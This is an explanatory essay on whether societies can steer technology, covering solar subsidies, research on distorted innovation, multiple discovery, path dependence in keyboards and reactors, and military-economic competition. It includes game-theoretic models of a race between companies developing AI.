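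Other governments then paid for a mass market. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. A German law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power for twenty years at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the price of ordinary power. Chinese manufacturers, helped by local governments and cheap loans from state banks, built huge factories to supply Germany and its neighbours.

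According to Our World in Data, a solar panel cost $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. In 2009, electricity from a new solar plant cost $359 per megawatt-hour without subsidy, about three times as much as electricity from a new coal plant. By 2019, solar power cost $40 and coal power cost $109. This comparison favors solar power because it leaves out the cost of storing electricity for the night. Still, developers in sunny places now build solar plants because they are cheap, as the model predicts once a clean technology has caught up.

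To encourage invention in solar power, governments had to support it specifically. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous summarise a study of rich countries in which rules requiring electricity companies to use renewable power of any kind led mainly to patents on wind power, which was already close to competitive. Solar power was further behind and needed its own subsidies. In another study, of 19 European countries, guaranteed prices like Germany's increased solar patenting.

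These governments may have changed the direction of energy technology, or only sped up a change that would have happened anyway. In the basic model they changed the direction, because without a subsidy scientists improve dirty machines forever. But the model assumes that clean inventors can't build on dirty technology and that fuel never runs short. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a version without those assumptions, in which the economy switches to clean research unaided, but too late to avoid great damage from climate change.

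The history of solar power fits the later switch better. Satellites and remote equipment gave manufacturers some customers without any climate policy, and the computer industry was learning to process silicon anyway. But the delay could have been very long. Panel prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled, so three doublings roughly halve the price. That takes about six years if subsidies make the total grow by 40% a year, and about 22 years in a niche market where it grows by 10% a year.

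So cheap solar power would probably have arrived without government policy, but decades later. That is still a lot of control, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and the climate depends on how much coal people burn before they switch.

### When profit points the wrong way

Governments have a reason to steer invention only if inventors would otherwise choose badly. Acemoglu (2023) argues in *Distorted Innovation* that inventors often do choose badly, even where competition works well at finding new methods. Some technologies do harm that their users don't pay for. Some earn higher markups over cost, and so attract more research than their benefits justify. Researchers may also crowd into whatever their colleagues admire.

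A less obvious distortion in automation arises when firms pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays a worker £100 a day, but she could earn at most £85 in another job. A machine that does her work for £90 saves the firm £10. But society pays £90 for the machine and gets only £85 of work from her elsewhere, so it loses £5. To measure the gap between the two wages, Acemoglu uses the typical fall in pay after someone loses a job, which he takes to be 15%.

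He estimates that in medicine, companies selling treatments charge 170% above cost, while those selling prevention charge 46% above cost. One melanoma drug cost $120,000 for a course that extended life by about four months. He combines such figures with estimates of how strongly research responds to profit, and compares the mix of technologies that markets produce with the best mix.

| Field | Technology that markets favour too much | Best ratio to the alternative, compared with the market's | Estimated loss |
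|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Automation, over tools that help workers | About 20% lower | About 1% of consumption |
| Medicine | Treatment, over prevention | About 55% lower | 5–6% of health consumption |
| Cars and energy | Fossil fuels, over clean technology | 43–56% lower | 2–3% of consumption |

The figures for energy count only climate damage to the United States, which Acemoglu puts at $26 per tonne of carbon dioxide out of $185 worldwide. If he counts all the damage, the best policy almost ends fossil-fuel research. The automation estimate is sensitive to the assumptions and sample used, and alternatives put the best ratio anywhere from 9% to 66% below the market's. Acemoglu calls the results suggestive, and that seems right. They are good evidence that the market's direction is not the best one available, but they don't establish how strongly a government should intervene.

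### Steering towards better jobs

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue for steering technology in directions that benefit workers. They disagree with "techno-fatalists", their term for people who think blind technological and market forces have settled our fate. They contrast navigation systems, which let people who don't know a city work there as drivers, with self-driving cars, which may leave drivers with nothing to do.

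The argument depends on how well a government can redistribute income. Suppose one technology produces 100 units of output and pays workers 50, while another produces 98 and pays them 60. A government that can redistribute freely should choose the first and transfer 10 units to the workers, leaving them with 60 and everyone else with 40 instead of 38. A government that can't may prefer the second, and could get firms to choose it by taxing technologies that lower poor people's earnings and subsidising those that raise them.

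Firms may not make that choice on their own, even when it would raise output. Korinek and Stiglitz show that when workers have bargaining power, a firm can profit from a less efficient technology that makes them easier to replace. Firms also undervalue the meaning and company that people find in their work. Governments already influence these decisions, perhaps without meaning to, because they tax labour more heavily than any other input and so reward firms for using less of it.

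*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), the latest version of the argument, argues that steering is worth more where welfare systems work badly. The value of steering rises at first as machines make labour less valuable, but past a certain point it falls, and governments do better to redistribute income. The paper is a theory of what governments should aim for. It assumes that a planner can choose the technology, so it isn't evidence that governments can steer invention in practice.

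### Ignorance, capture and foreign competitors

Critics of such policies say that officials don't know enough to direct research. Acemoglu acknowledges that many attempts to pick winning industries have failed, and cites the science writer Matt Ridley's view that innovation proceeds step by step and suffers when governments try to guide it. Acemoglu answers that a government can measure pollution or excessive markups and correct for them without knowing which invention will succeed.

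That answer works for a carbon tax but less well for solar panels. A policy that treated all clean power alike would mostly have paid for wind, so governments had to support solar specifically, even though it looked worse at the time. Solar succeeded, but it is the most famous success of this kind and therefore a poor basis for judging other attempts.

Interest groups may also take over a policy once they can profit from it. In the model of clean and dirty machines, the subsidy should end when clean technology takes the lead, but by then the companies that receive it have grown large enough to lobby for more. Acemoglu accepts that corruption and politics spoiled much past industrial policy, and leaves the remedy to future research. Governments can protect a policy by making it hard to change, which may also help it work. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite a finding that fuel prices influenced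 carmakers' research most in countries with French-style civil law, possibly because inventors there expected the rules to last.

If only some countries tax carbon, some dirty production moves elsewhere. Inventors follow the larger market, so dirty technology improves faster abroad, and in Hémous's model global emissions can rise. He proposes that the countries with the tax also subsidise clean technology and tax trade, so that their industries switch to clean production instead of moving abroad. In a two-country version of the original model, however, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in rich countries alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes.

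One country's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so subsidised inventions can spread abroad, just as polluting factories can move there. German households paid for much of the early market for solar panels, and people in countries with no climate policy can now buy cheap panels. In a study that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite, a given amount of support for wind power at home raised wind patenting 12 times as much as the same support abroad, but foreign markets were so much larger that together they had the greater effect. A small country can therefore do little to redirect a global industry by itself, but it can do much more if several large countries adopt similar policies.

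## Would the same technologies have been invented whatever people chose?

Fuel taxes led carmakers to shift research from engines to batteries. A determinist can answer that the laws of nature determine how both work, so governments changed only which one people improved first. Inventors who worked on the same problem without knowing of one another provide a test of this claim.

### Inventors who arrived together

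In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Smelters still use the process. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the American patent office within hours of each other.

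Barnett and colleagues, who compared humanity to a stream running into a valley, cite all three cases as evidence that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They call this order of prerequisites the tech tree. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces the idea to *Civilization*, a 1980 board game, later a popular video game, in which players must acquire certain technologies before others.

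Sociologists call these coincidences multiple discovery. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, counts 148 of them in William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas's 1922 list. At least six men on the list claimed to have independently powered a railway with electricity, and Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway may have been inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and claimed that multiples are the rule, so only discoveries made once need a special explanation. He thought that even those would have been multiples if rival researchers had carried on. Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions when he saw that others had started on them.

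### How common are multiples?

A long list of multiple inventions shows that they happen but not how often, because its compilers leave out inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that include them. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) looked for rival inventors of about 190 major inventions from a Wikipedia list.

| What researchers counted | Share with more than one inventor or team |
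|---|---|
| Academic research projects, 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| American patent applications, 1996–2012 | 0.02% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970: successes and near-successes | 38% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970: all plausible attempts and descriptions | 55% |

The figure for academic projects comes from a survey in which 63% of scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. Clancy roughly doubles that figure because scientists are on average halfway through their projects. The two answers are consistent, because someone who does 40 projects with a 2.5% risk in each has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

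Clancy uses such figures to estimate how likely someone else is to publish an idea that a researcher abandons. If the chance is 2–3% each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years. But promising ideas attract more people. Among proteins, the most popular group drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the yearly chance of publication is 10%, the chance that an idea stays unpublished for twenty years falls to 12%.

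Potter's results fit this pattern, since his list contains only inventions that turned out to matter. But he found no second success or near-success for 118 of the 190 inventions, so Merton's claim looks too strong even for major inventions, unless many rivals gave up when they heard that someone else had succeeded.

### Inventions that nobody made

Kelly also reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. The numbers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent chance events produce. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are largely interchangeable. But the same mathematics implies that people miss many inventions:

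share of possible inventions with k inventors = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

Here μ is the average number of people who succeed with each possible invention in some period. If μ is 1, 37% of the possible inventions have no inventor in that period, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. If later periods are the same, the share that still has no inventor falls to 14% after the second and 5% after the third. Almost every possible invention is eventually made, but the order depends largely on chance.

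μ is much lower for ideas that few people think worth pursuing. If it is 0.1, 74% of those ideas are still undiscovered after three periods. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight, because few people look for them.

Some inventions came much later than they could have. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes how Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate when a wide range of inventions first became feasible. Most followed soon afterwards. For instance, nobody could have flown an aeroplane before the 1880s, because engines were too heavy for their power, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete took far longer. René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up a sheet of paper. Chemists had known how to make ether for about three centuries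 before surgeons began using it to put patients to sleep in the 1840s.

Crawford (2022) points out that a delay needs explaining only if people could have built the invention and there was a market for it. Patients had surely wanted painless surgery for as long as there had been surgeons. Potter's search also unintentionally favours determinism, because it covers only inventions that someone eventually made. It can't include a device that has been feasible since 1700 but that nobody has thought of yet.

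### What counts as the same invention?

Robert Friedel and Paul Israel, in their history of Edison's electric light, list 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. Kelly concludes that the incandescent bulb was inevitable, but Edison's carbonised bamboo filament was not. He thinks personality, resources, culture and luck determine such details.

Almost any invention can be called inevitable if it is described vaguely enough, but adding enough detail rules that out for all of them. According to INSEAD Knowledge, social scientists have argued for decades, sometimes fiercely, about how much is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues write that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same way, which is a fairly specific claim and goes further than Kelly's evidence supports.

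Differences in detail between versions of the same invention can also have large consequences. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Kelly describes a comparison of their work by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart, who found that the teams used different notation and assumptions. Four teams treated the formula as mere theory, and of the two that used it in their experiments, one built the atomic bomb.

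### Shared knowledge

Independent inventors have often read the same books. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus on population. Sometimes inventors are less independent than they look. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently started only after taking apart a sample of Goodyear's.

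The economic historian Mokyr (2001) argues in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* that lists of multiples therefore address the wrong question. He asks instead whether anyone would have made a light bulb if Western scientists had never discovered electricity, and thinks the answer is basically no. He doesn't claim that Edison was indispensable. In his account, history can take a different course at three points. People may never notice the relevant regularity in nature, may notice it but not use it, or may invent a technique that their society doesn't adopt.

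Mokyr goes too far when he says that without the West, humanity would probably never have had computers or antibiotics. Europeans disrupted the other civilisations before anyone could see what scholars there would have discovered in another thousand years. But his objection to the lists is sound. Hall and Héroult both knew about cryolite and electrolysis, so their success shows that the last step was easy for a chemist of 1886, not that people were bound to learn about electrolysis.

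### Aztecs and Spaniards

Societies that had no contact provide a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Barnett and colleagues write, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids around public squares, used the concept of zero, wove cotton, traded with currency and constructed large stone buildings. Both also had monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve the problems a society faces, and compare this with the camera-like eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives.

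Luck can't plausibly explain all of these similarities, but they provide less evidence than they seem to. The Spaniards had not invented most of these things. Their zero, for example, came from India by way of the Islamic world. The comparison is therefore between the Old World and the Americas, the same separation that Kremer used to test whether larger populations invent faster, and it offers only a few independent cases.

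It also omits the differences. The Aztecs had no iron industry, gunpowder or wheeled vehicles. They knew about wheels, since people in Mesoamerica put them on toys. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology* explains that the region had no horses or oxen to pull a cart. In the Andes, llamas carried loads. The most densely settled land there was too steep for wheels, and people built mountain roads and suspension bridges of woven plant fibre.

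The Incas governed their Andean empire without a written script of the kind used in Europe or China. They kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords that messengers carried on foot through the mountains. Sapiens notes that a khipu is durable, easy to carry and unharmed by rain. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people wrote on whatever they had, such as clay, papyrus, bamboo or bark, but they treat writing itself as something that civilisations converge on, which is hard to reconcile with the Inca case.

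A determinist can say that the mountains explain why people used the khipu, and that a lack of draft animals explains why they had no carts. If so, nobody freely chose these technologies. But this would also mean that people in different surroundings develop different technologies, so the determinist has to give up the idea of a single tech tree.

### Do premodern societies count?

In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, argues that such divergences deserve more weight than they usually get, and he collects cases from premodern societies. Pacific navigators learned the sea from charts made of sticks. The people of Cahokia, near what is now St Louis, built a powerful hierarchical society without writing. The Khitan, who ruled much of northern China from the tenth century, had a dual government, with one administration for nomads and another for farmers. Maas may fairly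 count a dual government as a divergence, even though it is not a machine, because Barnett and colleagues count monarchs and tax officials among their convergences.

Determinists sometimes reply that these were not true technological civilisations. Maas considers several definitions of the term and finds fault with each. If a civilisation means a society with stone monuments, roads and a standing army, then all civilisations converge on those things by definition. If it means a society that left impressive remains, then which societies count depends on what survives. In the second century, for example, the Kushans built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, and lightning burned them down completely.

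A more serious proposal is to count only the societies whose technology led towards the Industrial Revolution. Maas answers that historians disagree about what the revolution needed. Only mining technology matters if cheap coal was decisive, but the printing press and its prerequisites matter more if the exchange of ideas was. He recommends counting all societies as evidence and weighing each case separately.

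Maas is clearly right about consistency. Anyone who cites the Aztecs as evidence of convergence can't dismiss the Incas as premodern. It is less clear how much we can learn about modern industry from either case. In a later essay that Maas quotes, Heilbroner wrote that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent because no "economic force field" guided it. Maas replies that premodern societies also innovated and that the difference is one of degree, but that difference may be large. Inca record-keepers did not have to compete with Spanish clerks until 1532, whereas a modern manufacturer can buy a rival's machine and copy it within months. However, if markets and rivalry remove the differences between societies' technologies, nature alone does not determine the path technology takes.

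### An urn with two colours

Markets can also affect which technologies people end up using. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people use them. Manufacturers get better at making the technology, repairers learn how to fix it, and other firms make parts for it. Early choices can then decide which technology prevails, which economists call path dependence.

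A simple version uses an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then keeps repeating this. Each colour stands for a technology and each added ball for a new user. With R red balls and B blue ones,

chance that the next ball is red = R / (R + B)

If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red rises from 50% to 67%. A second red draw raises it to 75%. Early draws matter most. In an urn with 60 red balls and 40 blue, another red draw raises the chance only from 60% to 60.4%.

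Red's share eventually settles, but before the first draw it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. After a single red draw, red has a 75% chance of ending up with the majority. Repeating the experiment with the same balls and rules would give a different result each time.

Both colours survive in this urn, but one would take over if the more popular technology attracted more than its proportional share of new users. Suppose the chance of adding a red ball is R² / (R² + B²). A technology with 60% of users then attracts 69% of new ones, and eventually every new ball is the same colour. This is lock-in, when switching isn't worthwhile for any single user even if a better technology exists.

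Lock-in can favour the worse technology even without bad luck. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first user sensibly picks A, and so does everyone after her. When A has 100 users it is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with as many users.

A government or a rich company could change the outcome by paying roughly the first twenty users to choose B. After that, B would be worth more than an untried A, and people would choose it without being paid. Path dependence therefore gives little support to determinism, but it also limits control. Steering costs little at the start, but nobody knows then which technology will turn out better, and by the time everyone knows, it has become expensive.

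### The keyboard dispute

In a 1985 article, the economic historian Paul David described how the QWERTY keyboard became standard. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners arrived at the layout in the 1870s, partly, in David's account, to keep the typewriter's metal type bars from jamming. Once typists had learned it, offices bought machines to suit them, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work, yet hardly anyone switched.

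The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's comparison badly flawed and noted that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. A government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining QWERTY typists, and later research found at most a small difference between the layouts. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had beaten other layouts in the early typewriter market. If retraining saved as much as the Navy reported, some company with hundreds of typists should have done it, since it would have kept the gain whatever other companies did.

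Liebowitz and Margolis focused on waste, and counted lock-in as a market failure only if people could have recognised a better alternative and switched to it at a cost worth paying. David's central question in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* is whether a process can escape the influence of its own history. Even if it can't, the result need not be inferior.

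Liebowitz and Margolis have the better case on the evidence about typing speed, but that doesn't support determinism. If several layouts work about equally well, efficiency doesn't explain why QWERTY won, and this layout from the 1870s now appears on telephones that have no type bars. French typists use a different layout, AZERTY, and type perfectly well. A determinist can accept all this with little damage to the position, because all these typists use a keyboard.

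### From submarines to power stations

The choice of nuclear reactor mattered more. Most power reactors use ordinary water (called "light water") to carry away heat and slow down neutrons. In a 1990 article, the economist Robin Cowan traced light water's dominance to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose it for submarines, which need compact reactors. The American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, and building on the naval work was the fastest way to get one.

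American manufacturers therefore had far more experience with light water than with any other design. Government support and low fixed-price contracts helped them to sell light-water reactors at home and in Europe. Britain and France had developed reactors that used graphite and gas, but France switched to light water in 1969. Cowan argued that light water may not have been the best choice for power stations, and that some engineers preferred gas-cooled designs.

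Nobody can settle whether those engineers were right, because reactor designs improve when engineers build and run many of them, and that happened on a large scale only with light water. Light water also had real advantages, including a cheap coolant and a supply of enriched uranium from the weapons programme. Cowan's history is therefore good evidence that military needs in the 1950s shaped civilian nuclear power for decades, but much weaker evidence that the world got the wrong reactor.

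Canada kept to a third design, which uses heavy water, and exported it to several countries, so lock-in was incomplete, at least where a government was willing to support an alternative. Nuclear power may have been inevitable, but the type of reactor affected who could also get a bomb. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, so their owners don't need enrichment plants, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied.

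### Who decides which bicycle works better?

The keyboard dispute was about typing speed, which everyone could measure in words per minute. In a 1984 article, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that people often disagree about what a machine is for, so no single measure can determine which design wins. Historians who take this view call themselves social constructivists.

Their best-known example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel gave more speed, but it also put the rider high above the road, at risk of pitching over the front. Athletic young men enjoyed the danger and the chance to show off. Many women and older men thought the machine unsafe, and women in long skirts could hardly ride it. Pinch and Bijker conclude that whether it worked depended on whom one asked.

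The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and thought the tyre ugly, but once riders who used it began winning races, they adopted it for speed rather than to reduce vibration. By the end of the 1890s most makers had settled on the "safety" bicycle, with two wheels of equal size, a chain and air-filled tyres.

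A determinist can point out that the argument over bicycle design ended with the safety bicycle, which suited nearly everybody, and that a cyclist from 1900 would recognise most bicycles today. This is a strong reply, because air-filled tyres were faster whatever cyclists had first thought of them, and cyclists accepted them for their speed. But rules can also produce agreement. The international cycling union banned recumbent bicycles from its races in 1934, after a rider on one broke the record for distance covered in an hour. Constructivists are more convincing when a technology serves conflicting purposes than when one design is better for almost every purpose.

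### Clancy's middle position

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy brings these arguments together. He starts from a thought experiment by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould expected a radically different result, and Clancy asks whether technology would also turn out differently.

Much of the evidence favours Gould. There are so many ways to combine existing technologies that inventors can try only a few, rather haphazardly. Some of the technologies they find get an early lead by accident, and success brings more success. Blind Electric Ray also quotes Arthur as saying that people would have developed different technologies if they had uncovered natural phenomena in a different order.

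Clancy then gives reasons why history would not diverge without limit. Most combinations may be useless, which would leave far fewer real options. People can discover the same regularity in nature by many routes. Inventors can also look ahead, whereas genetic mutations are blind, so a good idea that one generation misses is easier for the next to find. He concludes that policy can probably have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but suspects that the major paradigms would tend to appear eventually in some form.

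This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though "major paradigm" is a loose term. The conclusion is plausible if the term means something as broad as electric power or computing, but the evidence is against it if the term includes specific designs such as light-water reactors. Clancy also doesn't say how long "eventually" is, and three centuries without anaesthesia mattered greatly to the people who needed surgery. Barnett and colleagues agree with him about the broad kinds of technology, but they also claim that the order and manner of invention are roughly fixed, and the evidence for that is much thinner.

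### How to tell the two views apart

Researchers can replay the spread of a product, even if they can't replay history. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let thousands of people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They put some listeners into eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs, as judged by listeners who couldn't see the counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Engineers could run a similar test of invention by giving many separate teams the same problem and different starting tools, then comparing their designs.

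Secrecy creates natural experiments that test whether someone else would have made the same invention. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption method that the agency kept secret until 1997. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the same method in 1977 without knowing of his work. This is a very clear case of independent invention, because the later inventors could neither copy the idea nor abandon their work after learning that someone already had it.

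Researchers who are cut off from each other for longer seem to diverge more. Clancy describes research which found that during the First World War, citations of enemy scientists' papers fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed fields that Americans had hardly touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

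Clancy proposes a way to turn these stories into a measurement. Researchers could take the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that had not reached the West and count how many had an American counterpart. They would need to decide beforehand how similar two results must be and how many years to allow, so that neither side could adjust the description afterwards. With a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, about 88 of the hundred should have a counterpart within twenty years. With the 2–3% that Clancy estimates for ordinary research, only 33 to 46 should. Even a count of 88 would be better evidence about theorems than about machines, because mathematicians in Moscow and Harvard had to obey the same logic, while engineers can often solve one problem with several different designs.

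## Can competition force societies to adopt technologies they would rather refuse?

A society may be unable to refuse a technology, even if inventors could have built something else. When its neighbours adopt a new weapon or a cheaper way of working, it may have to follow, even if everyone would have been happier without it.

### A game for two countries

Suppose two rival countries can each adopt a new weapon or refuse it. The weapon is expensive and dangerous to keep, so both would rather that neither had it, but if only one has it, that country can bully the other. The table shows each country's score for each outcome, and higher scores are better.

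| | B refuses | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 12 |
| A adopts | A 12, B 2 | A 6, B 6 |

If A expects B to refuse, A scores 10 by refusing and 12 by adopting. If A expects B to adopt, A scores 2 by refusing and 6 by adopting. Adopting is better either way, and B is in the same position, so both adopt and score 6, when they could have scored 10 by both refusing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the weapon wouldn't help, because both governments already know they would be better off if neither had it.

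The trap depends on the payoffs, and people can change some of them. Suppose a treaty takes 3 points from every adopter through fines or lost trade. Adopting alone now scores only 9, so a country that trusts its rival to refuse will refuse too. But a country that expects its rival to adopt will still adopt, because that scores 3 and refusing scores 2. Mutual refusal and mutual adoption are now both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its choice alone, and which one they reach depends on trust. With a penalty of 5 points, refusing scores higher whatever the rival does.

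If a sea or a strong ally protects the country that refuses, raising its score from 2 to 7, that country no longer needs to copy its rival. But the rival still gains by adopting, so one country ends up with the weapon.

Countries that face the same choice every year have another way to avoid adopting the technology. Each can refuse until the other adopts, and then adopt forever. A country that adopts first gains 2 points in the first year but loses 4 in every later year, so adopting first brings no net gain if each year matters to the country at least a third as much as the year before. The threat of permanent adoption fails if a country can adopt in secret, or if a year's lead is enough to win for good.

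Researchers have had people play a longer version of this game, in which two companies race to develop AI (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). In each round, a company either works safely and advances one step or works unsafely and advances one and a half. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in the lead at the end wins a prize. But unsafe work adds to the risk of a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned.

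*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the equilibria for companies that either always work safely or never do. Two safe companies earn 59 each, and two unsafe ones earn 68 each if they avoid a setback. When a safe company meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 5.4 and the unsafe one 121.6, again if it avoids a setback. What happens then depends on how likely a setback is for a company that never works safely:

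| Chance of a setback | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both work unsafely, and earn more than if both worked safely |
| 13% to 51.5% | Both work unsafely, although both would earn more by working safely |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both safe and both unsafe are equilibria |
| Above 92.1% | Both work safely |

So the companies are trapped only in the second row. The setback in this game hurts only the company that causes it. Danger to the public wouldn't change any of these thresholds unless a court or regulator made the company pay for it. According to the experiment's title, falling behind also pushed players towards unsafe work, an effect that a comparison of fixed policies can't capture.

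Inspection can remove the trap as well. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), companies share a market in proportion to their speed, and a company caught working unsafely earns nothing from its product. If two companies share a market worth 100 and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, a company that cuts corners against a safe rival raises its share from 50 to 60. With a 20% chance of getting caught, it can expect only 48, less than the 50 it would earn by working safely. The chance has to be higher to deter it if precautions are expensive, because cutting corners then saves more money.

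### Military-economic adaptationism

In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe built a theory of history on this kind of pressure. The theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, has three conditions. Groups must compete intensely and for a long time. New technology must make new ways of organising a society possible. Some of these must give the groups that adopt them a military or economic advantage.

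When all three hold, advantageous ways of living spread, because some groups copy them and others lose land, people and wealth to the groups that already have them. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he agreed with a historian's remark that technology merely opens a door, but added that military and economic competition "forces us through."

The theory implies that people's wishes matter less the harder they have to compete, but not that the results are good for them. Dafoe's example is farming, which spread even though it probably left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. A society can also defeat its neighbours and then fail to survive because it ruins the land it lives on. Competition still leaves people free wherever a choice makes no difference to wealth or power. For example, an army may have to carry rifles but can choose its uniforms.

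Actual defeats are too rare to explain most adoption. Dafoe explains the rest by vicarious selection, in which people imagine what competition would reward and adopt it in advance. He takes the idea from a historian of aviation. Engineers can learn that a wing is bad by testing a model in a wind tunnel, without building a plane and crashing it. Similarly, a general can read about another country's war and order new guns before anyone attacks.

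This makes the theory far more plausible, but it also gives beliefs a larger role. A wind tunnel gives roughly the right answer because air behaves the same way inside it as outside. A government guessing at a rival's plans has no such check, and may adopt a weapon to get ahead of rivals who aren't developing one.

### Free choices and fixed patterns

In Dafoe's view, how much choice scholars find in the history of technology depends on how closely they look. Those who study the people who designed a particular machine find arguments, accidents and abandoned plans, while those who study thousands of years find trends that hardly seem to depend on anyone, such as faster transport and larger supplies of energy.

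Dafoe compares the study of technology to the study of water. Some scientists show that wind makes ripples, and others show that thrown stones do. Another notices that the water rises whenever the moon is overhead, but can't say how the moon could move it. The others would be wrong to dismiss her finding, but she owes them an explanation. Dafoe's explanation for the long-term trends in technology is competition.

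Competition could make a technology dominant even if most societies refuse it. Suppose ten societies have equal resources, and the ruler of one adopts a new way of farming on a whim, while the other nine refuse it for their own reasons. If the adopter's resources grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's, its share of the total rises from 10% to 12.5% in 25 years, a change that a historian of that ruler's reign could easily miss. After 500 years, its share is 94%.

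Everybody in this example chose freely and nobody changed their mind, yet the result would have been much the same if a different ruler had adopted the new farming on a whim. It can therefore be true both that the ruler could easily have refused and that the new farming was very likely to spread. But this outcome requires that at least one society adopts it, that the advantage lasts for centuries, and that the other nine societies do not unite against the tenth while they are still larger.

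### Japan and the gun

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. He told 80,000 Hours that they "sort of uninvented" firearms by gathering the gunsmiths in one place and paying them not to make guns until the Japanese had forgotten how. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, had made a similar story famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. The shoguns could safely give up firearms because they had ended a century of civil war and the sea kept foreign armies away.

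In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships to demand trade. He demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, reformers took power in the emperor's name in the Meiji Restoration and sent people abroad to study Western industry. Within a few decades, Japan was strong enough to fight Western powers for control of Asia. Dafoe concludes that Japan could refuse modern weapons only as long as the West chose not to interfere.

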